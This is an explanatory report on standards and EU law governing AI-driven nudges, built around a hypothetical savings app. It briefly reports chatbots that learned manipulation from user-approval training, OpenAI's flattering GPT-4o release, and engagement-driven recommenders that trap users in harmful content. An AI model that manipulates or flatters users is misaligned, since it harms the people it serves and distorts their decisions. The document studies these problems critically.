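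The public in Germany could comment on the draft from 3 July to 3 September 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. ISO lists the draft in the enquiry phase, when national standards bodies comment and vote, so its requirements may still change.

The full draft is on sale, but anyone can read its table of contents in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The table below lists the main steps in order, with hypothetical examples of what the savings app's team might do at each one.

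| Step in the draft | Example for the savings app |
|---|---|
| Describe the system, its area of use and its goals | State that the app aims to raise retirement income |
| Identify the nudges | List the default, the reminders and any prompts the software has learned by itself |
| Examine the choice architecture | Compare how the sign-up screen looks to an employee and to a freelancer |
| Identify risks from several disciplines | Ask a debt adviser what could go wrong |
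| Analyse ethical foresight | Consider what would happen if the prompts became twice as effective |
| Assess the ethical risks | Estimate how many users would go overdrawn, and by how much |
| Apply a threshold of ethical neutrality | Decide whether the remaining harm is small enough |
| Declare ethical neutrality | Sign a statement that it is |
| Monitor | Compare overdrafts with those of users who don't get the nudge |
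| Mitigate | Lower the default or restore users' old contributions |

A debt adviser would probably notice that the app ignores ready cash, so this process gives the team a good chance of finding a value it left out. But headings can't show how strict the requirements are, whose judgement of harm counts, or whether anyone outside the company checks the declaration. The clause on the threshold takes up less than a page, while the annex of use cases fills 13. Its illustrations mostly concern shopping and online accounts, such as coupons, delivery costs and account deletion. None of the captions mentions a decision like choosing a pension, where harm may take years to appear.

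The current draft of the standard also covers only nudges that AI enhances. The European proposal likewise excluded nudges that people design into software with fixed rules, on the grounds that it is clear who is responsible for them. If the savings app starts every new user at 5 percent, that default probably falls outside the standard, while a prompt that the app has learned to send falls inside. Both can leave a user without cash for the same reason, so the team should assess both.

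### Whether a nudge can be ethically neutral

One objection to the declaration of neutrality is that a nudge steers people by definition, and Thaler and Sunstein argue that no way of presenting options is neutral. The savings app's makers could not sensibly declare that their default has no influence.

The term "moral neutrality" may have a more modest meaning. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children*, which refers to the European nudging project as parallel work, also aims at it. It treats nudges as neither good nor bad in themselves, but as harmful when combined with other risks. Its risk factors include a system that keeps learning, an open environment with many participants, slow detection of problems, and an audience with limited understanding or self-control. A company moves towards neutrality by reducing these factors, and it may still influence people.

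Children meet several of these conditions at once. In one of the framework's examples, a social media system detects a girl's interests and steers her towards influencers who promote a stereotyped idea of femininity. She may conclude that this is how she ought to be. Since children may not yet have settled values, the company can't defend the nudge by saying it matched hers.

The framework's four groups of criteria cover the company's oversight, the AI system, the children who use it and the nudges. Auditors check, for instance, whether the company has a procedure for balancing a child's interests against shareholders' interests, and whether experts in developmental psychology have assessed nudges that rely on language. They also check whether the company records and justifies its ethical decisions, but they judge the justification "not ethically but procedurally". A company could therefore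 meet that criterion by documenting why it put its shareholders first. The framework doesn't yet include a way to score companies, and its designers acknowledge that it still needs testing in practice.

This reading answers the objection that nudges always have influence, but it doesn't specify a baseline for neutrality. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for Edna, who wanted to join her pension plan. How the assessors add up harm also matters. If a default benefits 80 users by $100 each and costs 16 others $500 each, the gains and losses are both $8,000. A threshold based on the net total would count that default as neutral despite the losses to those 16 people.

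A declaration would therefore be more useful if it named the comparison, the groups and the limit. The savings app's makers could declare that overdrafts among freelancers rose by less than 2 percentage points compared with similar users who didn't get the default. Others could then check the claim or argue that the limit was too high.

### IEEE's unfinished nudging standard

The engineers' association IEEE authorised work on a nudging standard, P7008, in June 2017. The original authorisation, IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017), gave August 2019 as the planned completion date. More than seven years after that date, P7008 is still a draft.

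Its scope has since changed. The 2017 version was to set out typical nudges, which it defined as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. That definition covered both the texts reminding Luke to take his heart pills and a deceptive cancel button. The newer scope, in IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, covers systems that "adaptively influence behavior by subtle means". It no longer requires that anyone designed the influence, so it could apply if the savings app learned by itself that stories about poor pensioners raise its ratings.

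The new scope also replaces the catalogue of nudges with processes for design, monitoring and evaluation. Organisations must produce specific documents to show that they have taken adequate steps to prevent and reduce harm. The scope doesn't list these documents, but for the savings app they might include a record of whose judgement each nudge relies on and the overdraft limit at which the team will pause it. If the team must date and file that limit before launch, it can't quietly relax the limit after seeing the results. The document proves only that the team set a limit, so an auditor would also need the overdraft figures to check whether the app stayed within it.

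### From people's values to requirements

IEEE 7000 is a voluntary standard for handling values in the design of any product or service. IEEE published it in 2021, and ISO and the IEC adopted it the following year as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, *Standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design* (2022). Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022) reports that 154 experts took part in developing it at some point over five years and that it received 93 percent approval in the final ballot.

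The clearest account of how it works is by Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*. Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard. Applied to the savings app, the process would run as follows:

1. *Explore the setting.* The team describes how the app will work and whom it affects, with help from a "Value Lead" who knows both ethics and engineering. The team shouldn't begin with a ready-made list of values. When students in Vienna analysed a location-tracking system for older customers of a fashion shop, a group that had read such a list named privacy as the main issue. Another group visited the shop and found that customers cared most about getting help quickly.
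2. *Collect values.* The team and the people affected answer three questions, each drawn from a tradition in moral philosophy. What would be the good and bad effects if very many people used the app? How would it change users' characters over time? Which principles does the team think society should preserve? The second question might reveal that users could forget how to budget. If the local culture has another ethical tradition, the team adds a question based on it.
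3. *Group the values.* A core value such as financial security gets a list of "value qualities", the specific forms it takes for these users. One might be that a user can reach her money within a day. The team then consults laws and philosophical literature for qualities that nobody mentioned.
4. *Rank the groups.* Executives and representatives of the people affected decide which core values matter most. They consider seven criteria, including whether the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking.
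5. *Write requirements.* The team turns each quality into an "ethical value requirement", if possible one it can test. For example, after any rise in contributions, a user must have at least £200 left once she has paid the month's bills.
6. *Look for threats.* The team works out how the app could fail each requirement and adds a control. If a user pays her mother's care bills from an account that the app can't see, the control might be to ask her before every rise. When the stakes are high, the team also estimates how likely and how serious each threat is.
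7. *Keep the records linked.* A "Value Register" connects every control to the requirement and value behind it. After launch, the team records whether users actually got the benefit, and repeats the analysis if they didn't.

This process is thorough in identifying values. In three case studies, the average participant named 16 to 19 of them. For a telemedicine start-up, students identified 54 possible harms to values and 63 possible benefits. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the method uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. These figures count what people thought of during design, so they don't show that the finished products harmed fewer users.

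The links between records are useful for repairing errors. Suppose an engineer wants to remove the question before each rise because users find it annoying. She can see in the register that the question protects people whose bills the app has no data on. Without that record, she might delete the question as unnecessary.

Ranking is the weakest step for a nudging system because it doesn't specify how much more one value matters than another. Suppose the team ranks retirement income above ready cash. Weights of 0.51 and 0.9 on later income both fit that ranking, but they lead to different plans because they fall on opposite sides of the earlier example's switching point of 5/9. Spiekermann and Winkler explain that the standard deliberately avoids treating core values as trade-offs. A development team can use a ranking to decide what to build first, but a selection rule has to make the trade-off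 for every user. The £200 requirement helps because it works as a floor whichever weight is correct.

The organisation also does the ranking, whereas the savings app's designers have decided that each user should judge the balance for herself. They could use IEEE 7000 to find out which values and protections the app needs, then ask each user how much weight she gives each value.

The method is hard to apply late in development. In the telemedicine case, managers were reluctant to change the product because they had already fixed its business purpose. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said the method would change 80 to 85 percent of how one designs a system, though he would use it again. A small company with a finished app may therefore do better to start with one nudge that affects many users, such as the default contribution.

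### Shorter guides for people who design nudges

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), a collection of recommendations for AI, recommends that people opt in to nudges explicitly and be able to recognise a nudge, check the facts behind it and reject it. The system should record how and why people were nudged, and by whom. The document also recommends extra protection for children and other vulnerable people, and says companies should get explicit consent before collecting data that could reveal how susceptible someone is to a nudge.

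The last recommendation addresses a danger that Gorman and Armstrong demonstrated with their simulated video service. The requirement to opt in is harder to accept for defaults, because people like Edna, who never get round to joining a pension plan, might not opt in to automatic enrolment. Consent also doesn't correct the system's model of a user's values, so someone who agrees to prompts about saving can still run out of cash because of them.

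Behavioural scientists who advise governments have a shorter tool. In *Nudge FORGOOD* (2022), Leonhard Lades and Liam Delaney arrange the main ethical questions under seven headings:

- *Fairness*: who gains, and who loses?
- *Openness*: is the nudge open, or hidden and manipulative?
- *Respect*: does it respect people's autonomy, dignity and privacy?
- *Goals*: does it serve good and legitimate ends?
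- *Opinions*: do people accept both the ends and the means?
- *Options*: would another policy work better?
- *Delegation*: do those who nudge have the right and the ability to do so?

The savings app's team could go through this checklist in an afternoon. It would have to consider freelancers under fairness, compare its default with active choice under options, and consider under delegation what authority an app's maker has over its users' pensions. The checklist doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so a team that already believes in its default can answer every question favourably. The checklist would work better if someone outside the team answered it first.

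### Rules for chatbots and artificial companions

Chatbots can appear sympathetic when they give advice. IEEE 7014 is a standard on *emulated empathy*, in which a system responds to a person's emotions as if it understood or shared them. A recommended practice, P7014.1 (IEEE, 2026), extends the standard to general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants or partners.

Emulated empathy can make a nudge more effective without making it better for the person. If the savings app tells a user "I can see how much your old age worries you", she may trust its suggestion more, but the app still has no information about her mother's care costs. A team should test the sympathetic wording separately from the advice. If the wording raises contributions among users who already have too little cash, it makes an existing value error more harmful.

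AI developers also write rules for their own models. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI says that, within the company's fixed boundaries, its models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest signal of that. This is a sensible starting point because people can mention values that the designers forgot, and it gives them a simple way to correct the model.

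But an instruction is a stated preference, so it can omit whatever the person assumes the chatbot already knows. Instructions can also conflict. Ted might ask on Monday for help to stop smoking and on Friday for the nearest tobacconist. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for judgement in such cases, but Zhang's comparison of twelve models suggests that they are likely to judge differently. OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o showed that written rules also need testing.

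### Which value errors the guidance covers

The documents overlap a good deal, but they cover the five forms of value error unevenly. The last column below lists what their published requirements and scopes do not address. The final texts of the two nudging standards may fill some of these gaps.

| Value error | Safeguards that help | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A value left out | IEEE 7000's three questions; risk identification from several disciplines in the ISO/IEC draft; child experts in the audit framework | People may not mention a value that they assume the system already knows about |
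| A bad proxy | IEEE 7000's testable requirements and its checks after launch; evaluation under P7008 | No clear duty to compare the target with a separate measure of how users fare |
| Wrong weights | IEEE 7000's ranking, and floors written as requirements | A ranking doesn't show how much of one value a person would give up for another |
| One person's values applied to another | FORGOOD's fairness question; extra protection for vulnerable people in *Ethically Aligned Design* and the audit framework | These protect groups, and someone can differ from everyone else in her group |
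| Out-of-date values | Monitoring in both nudging standards; new analysis under IEEE 7000; users' instructions to a chatbot | No expiry date for a person's answers, and no test of whether the system changed her values |

The guidance is strongest on omitted values, probably because a committee can require a company to consult people without knowing its product. Weights are harder to address, because someone has to collect trade-offs from individual users and decide what to do when those trade-offs are inconsistent. A team that follows all this guidance would still need the choices between plans, the separate outcome measures and the comparison with users who get no prompts.

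Some safeguards can also conflict. If the team needs explicit consent before it collects data on users' susceptibility, many users will refuse, making it harder to discover that the prompts work mainly on people with little cash. The team could instead measure this in a small group of volunteers, delete the individual records afterwards and use only the overall result.

### Following a process without getting a good result

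Most of this guidance tells companies what steps to take, not what results to achieve. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the European Union, criticises AI standards for this in *Bias baked in* (2025). It quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, who warns that a company can complete every required step while the harm remains. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee on AI standards, conceded that a focus on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce.

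ISO/IEC/IEEE warn in the notices printed with IEEE 7000 that IEEE does not independently test the information in its standards or the soundness of any judgements in them. So a label saying that a product follows such a standard is weak evidence that the product is good for its users.

Defenders can reply that one standard can't set the right limit for every product. A limit on the rate of overdrafts makes sense for a savings app but not for a video game. A general standard can still require each company to choose a limit and test it. Spiekermann and Winkler want ethical requirements to include measurable thresholds where possible.

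This is a good reply, but it lets companies choose easy limits. Suppose two savings apps each have 10,000 users. One allows no more than 1 user in 20 to go overdrawn in a year, and the other allows 1 in 5. The second could follow the same process just as carefully and accept up to 2,000 overdrawn users instead of 500. If both had to publish their limits and results, customers could at least see the difference. A regulator or an industry body could go further and set a common limit for all savings apps.

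Standards can contain stricter tests. In its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the European Commission describes its checklist for assessing standards that support the EU's AI Act. Under this checklist, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. Such tests are easier to write for a system's accuracy than for its effect on someone's life, but the share of users who go overdrawn can also be measured.

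### Who writes the standards

Critics also object that companies do much of the writing of the standards they have to follow. Corporate Europe Observatory searched online for members of the European committee on AI standards, JTC 21, which is also responsible for the European version of the nudging draft. Of the 143 people it found who said they were involved, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55 percent. Only 13 came from civil society.

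The European Commission replies that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a survey of the committee. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of 195 eligible people answered and that the sample may not be representative.

The two counts can be reconciled. If the survey found a narrow majority of 74 people from outside industry, their share of all 195 could be between 38 and 63 percent, depending on who the other 49 were. That range includes the campaigners' figure of 45 percent. Neither count covers the international group that is drafting the nudging standard.

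A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that they all had the same line manager. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) found that most experts saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful civil society participation, including the time required and the complexity of the process.

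The Commission defends a central role for industry on the grounds that the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It also funds public-interest groups to take part, including an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC for its work on standards of all kinds. University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a larger change proposed by some academics, a second track in which the Commission itself would preside over drafting standards that support digital laws.

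Industry engineers know best how to log every prompt an app sends and how to detect one the software has learned by itself, but they have no special knowledge of how many extra overdrafts are acceptable in return for larger pensions. A standards committee that sets a threshold of ethical neutrality should therefore hear from debt advisers and people who have been overdrawn, and publish the reasons for its choice.

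## What the law forbids and what it leaves to designers

The savings app's makers can choose whether to follow a technical standard, but they must obey the law. Lawmakers wrote the rules on influence mostly to stop people who use tricks, such as a shop that invents a shortage to hurry its customers. The app's makers mean well but forgot that people need ready cash. A rule applies to them only if it doesn't require bad intent and it covers harm caused without tricks. Under European Union rules, good intentions are a weak defence, but a company that uses no tricks is usually safe.

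### The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article's ban on manipulation applies to an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
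- These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Because of the words "or the effect", a company can break the rule without wanting to distort anyone's choices. Under the Act's recitals, it need not have intended the harm either. Although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent, the European Commission interprets it broadly in its guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind the courts. The Commission includes systems that pick up manipulation from their training data, or learn it because it earns good ratings from people. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval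 learned it the second way, so "nobody planned it" would be a poor defence for a company that released one.

The savings app's default contribution does not meet the first condition, because a rate of 8 percent that is displayed openly and described accurately is neither subliminal nor deceptive, even if it leads a user into debt. The stories about poor pensioners are a closer case, because the app picks them for their effect on the user and doesn't tell her so.

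Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban applies even if the system uses no hidden or deceptive technique, but the system must still distort behaviour and the harm must still be significant. A user who lives from one payday to the next may well count as vulnerable. If the app learns that overdrawn users give in to prompts more easily and sends them more, it is arguably exploiting their situation. It is hard to call it exploitation when the app neglects their situation, sending everyone the same prompts because it has no information about overdrafts.

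The requirement of significant harm excludes many other cases. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and whether small harms add up. One overdraft fee would hardly qualify, but a year of growing debt might. According to the guidelines, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking isn't banned, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. An app could therefore steer Ted away from cigarettes without his noticing and still comply with this article.

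Outside these bans, Goodwin (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act places minimal obligations on most chatbots and customer-service assistants.

### Interfaces and recommenders under the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through their interfaces, or otherwise materially impairing users' ability to make free and informed decisions. A breach requires neither intent nor significant harm. But the article covers only online platforms, meaning services that publish what their users post or offer, and it exempts practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. A newspaper that hides the cancel button on its own site is subject to consumer law instead. The savings app isn't a platform, so Article 25 doesn't apply to it.

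The DSA also requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and let users switch between any options the platform offers. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling. People can then leave a feed that is based on a wrong model of them, and the Twitter users whom Milli and colleagues surveyed would have welcomed this for political tweets. But the platform doesn't have to correct its model of the users who keep the profiled feed.

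Articles 34 and 35 come closer to requiring that. The largest platforms must assess the risks that arise from how their systems work, including risks to users' well-being, and take reasonable and effective measures against them. The Commission is now investigating TikTok under these duties. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes three sets of preliminary findings from this year. In February the Commission objected to TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations, and in July to how it protects minors. On 6 November it objected to how the "For You" feed can lead people to more and more videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

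The November finding describes a bad proxy. According to the Commission's press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the system treats watching or liking such videos as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more of them. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may watch a weight-loss video to the end because she finds it hard to look away. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok had identified some of the problems in its risk assessments, but the Commission's investigators found that it hadn't analysed them properly or set suitable safeguards.

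TikTok disputes the findings and can still respond to the evidence, so the Commission has not yet established a breach. If it does, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. The breach would be a failure to assess and reduce the risk properly, so a platform that did both diligently could comply and still misjudge some of its users. Smaller services have no such duty to assess and reduce the risk.

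### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would apply to far more companies. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply a year after the law enters into force.

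Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise to materially distort their economic behaviour. The DSA also bans manipulative interfaces, but its ban doesn't cover most shops, newspapers or savings apps. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would close this gap, which the DSA's exceptions leave open. The gap undermines the argument, made by Apple, Google, TikTok and others during the public consultation, that existing law already deals with these harms. European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* says this argument has "surface appeal", since the DSA has its own ban.

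An annex would ban particular designs in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, counts ten of these designs, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. The Commission could fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover in cross-border cases that it handles itself.

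Designers who mean well could break these rules. The list includes repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. If a user turns down a higher pension contribution and the app asks again every month, a sincere belief that she needs a bigger pension would probably not excuse its designers.

The general ban is less likely to apply to a bad default. In existing consumer law, distorting someone's behaviour means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. If the app shows the user how much cash she will have left each month and how hard it is to withdraw money early, she can make an informed decision, so the default is probably lawful even if it suits her badly. If it shows her only a chart of her income at seventy, a regulator could object to what it left out.

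The proposal also protects vulnerable people, and it recognises that a misfortune can make anyone vulnerable. But its ban on harmful personalised prices applies only when a trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that a customer is a minor or vulnerable, and traders don't have to collect extra data to find out. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, objects that companies could keep charging such people personalised prices whenever they lack that certainty. The rule protects privacy, but it also exposes companies to less legal risk if they don't check whether a customer is vulnerable. Designers shouldn't copy this reasoning, because an app that never checks for overdrafts is no safer for users who have them.

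### Who should switch off addictive features

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the Commission's proposals for the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, presented in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act concerns features such as endless scrolling, autoplay, streaks (counts of consecutive days of use) and some interactions with AI. Stanciuc reports that it would cover features that companies design to encourage compulsive use and those that they could reasonably foresee would encourage it.

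Under the foreseeability test, a company whose algorithm learns by itself that streaks keep people online could not excuse itself by saying that no employee wanted this. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that addictive designs "predictably stem" from business models that depend on engagement, which would make such designs foreseeable. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law could therefore protect people who lose only their time.

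For adults, though, the main remedy is an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises this for leaving people to protect themselves against features that companies design, test and profit from. The Commission considered switching such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt businesses and consumers' experience. Among people in the public consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 percent wanted an opt-in. That figure is weak evidence of what consumers in general want, since it leaves out everyone who opposed action or didn't take part.

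Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, defends the off switch by arguing that many adults like these features. Her examples are streaks for exercising or learning a language (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, predicts that the switch will become another "stupid cookie banner".

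Virkkunen has a point about streaks. Suppose that 60 of a language app's 100 adult users want them, 40 would be better off without them, and only a quarter of people change a setting that doesn't suit them. With streaks on by default, 30 users are left with a feature that harms them. With streaks off, 45 go without a feature they want. Having streaks on by default is then better unless an unwanted streak does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a missing one.

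The law could switch off endless scrolling and autoplay by default and let companies offer streaks to people who have set themselves a goal. If endless scrolling is off, people who miss it only have to tap for the next page, but leaving it on may cause someone who can't stop to lose an evening, and that person is also less likely to break off and look for the setting. For children, the KIDS Act would ban addictive features altogether.

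### AI agents that buy on a person's behalf

For AI agents, the Commission opted for active choice. Under Article 26, an agent that can conclude contracts must ask the consumer on first use whether she wants to confirm every purchase, only some, or none. If she chooses "some", she sets the criteria, such as a maximum price, and she can change her mind at any time. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes another clause as the sharpest. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has any conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and get her confirmation, even if she has told it to act alone.

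This protects her more from an agent that serves somebody else than from one that misunderstands her. A subscription-funded agent could keep ordering bacon within her price limit for months after her daughter became a vegetarian, because her criteria cover only what she thought to mention. The article also excludes financial services, so it would probably not apply if the savings app started to move her money by itself.

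### Britain's children's code and an American lawsuit

Britain's data protection regulator uses a children's code to help enforce privacy law. The code covers online services that under-18s are likely to use. Under the code, companies should treat a child's best interests as a primary consideration. They should not nudge children into giving up unnecessary data or weakening their privacy settings, and should keep profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason. They also should not use children's data in ways shown to harm their well-being. A company can fall short of these standards without meaning any harm, but the code applies to a nudge only where personal data are involved.

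In the United States, people have sued chatbot makers under ordinary product liability law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the company behind a companion app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence and defective design. Neither requires proof that the company wanted to hurt anyone, so a company can be liable for an honest mistake. But this kind of law applies only after serious harm, and the family has to show that the design caused it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

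### The honest mistake

European law would treat four versions of the savings app very differently:

| What the app does | Most relevant rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Hides how hard it is to withdraw money | Existing consumer law; Article 10 of the proposal | Unlawful |
| Learns that overdrawn users give in easily, and targets them | The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability | Unlawful if the harm is significant |
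| Asks again every month after a refusal | The proposed blacklist | Probably banned if the proposal passes |
| Explains everything, starts everyone at 8 percent and ignores their need for cash | None of these rules | Lawful |

The law therefore prohibits deception, exploitation and some harm to minors, often without requiring proof of intent. It will also cover some bad proxies on very large platforms if the case against TikTok succeeds. As long as designers inform people properly, the law leaves them to deal with omitted values, wrong weights, outdated answers and defaults that suit somebody else.

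Lawmakers have a good reason not to ban defaults for misjudging people's values. To enforce such a ban, a court would need to know what those values are, and it would face the same disputes about welfare as the designers. The law can still require companies to ask people about their goals and needs. Before recommending an investment, an adviser in the EU must find out about the client's goals and finances, including how large a loss the client could bear. A savings app that only sets a default may not count as an adviser, but lawmakers could also require it to ask each user how much cash she needs within reach before it suggests a savings rate. The designers would still have to decide how much her answer should lower the rate.
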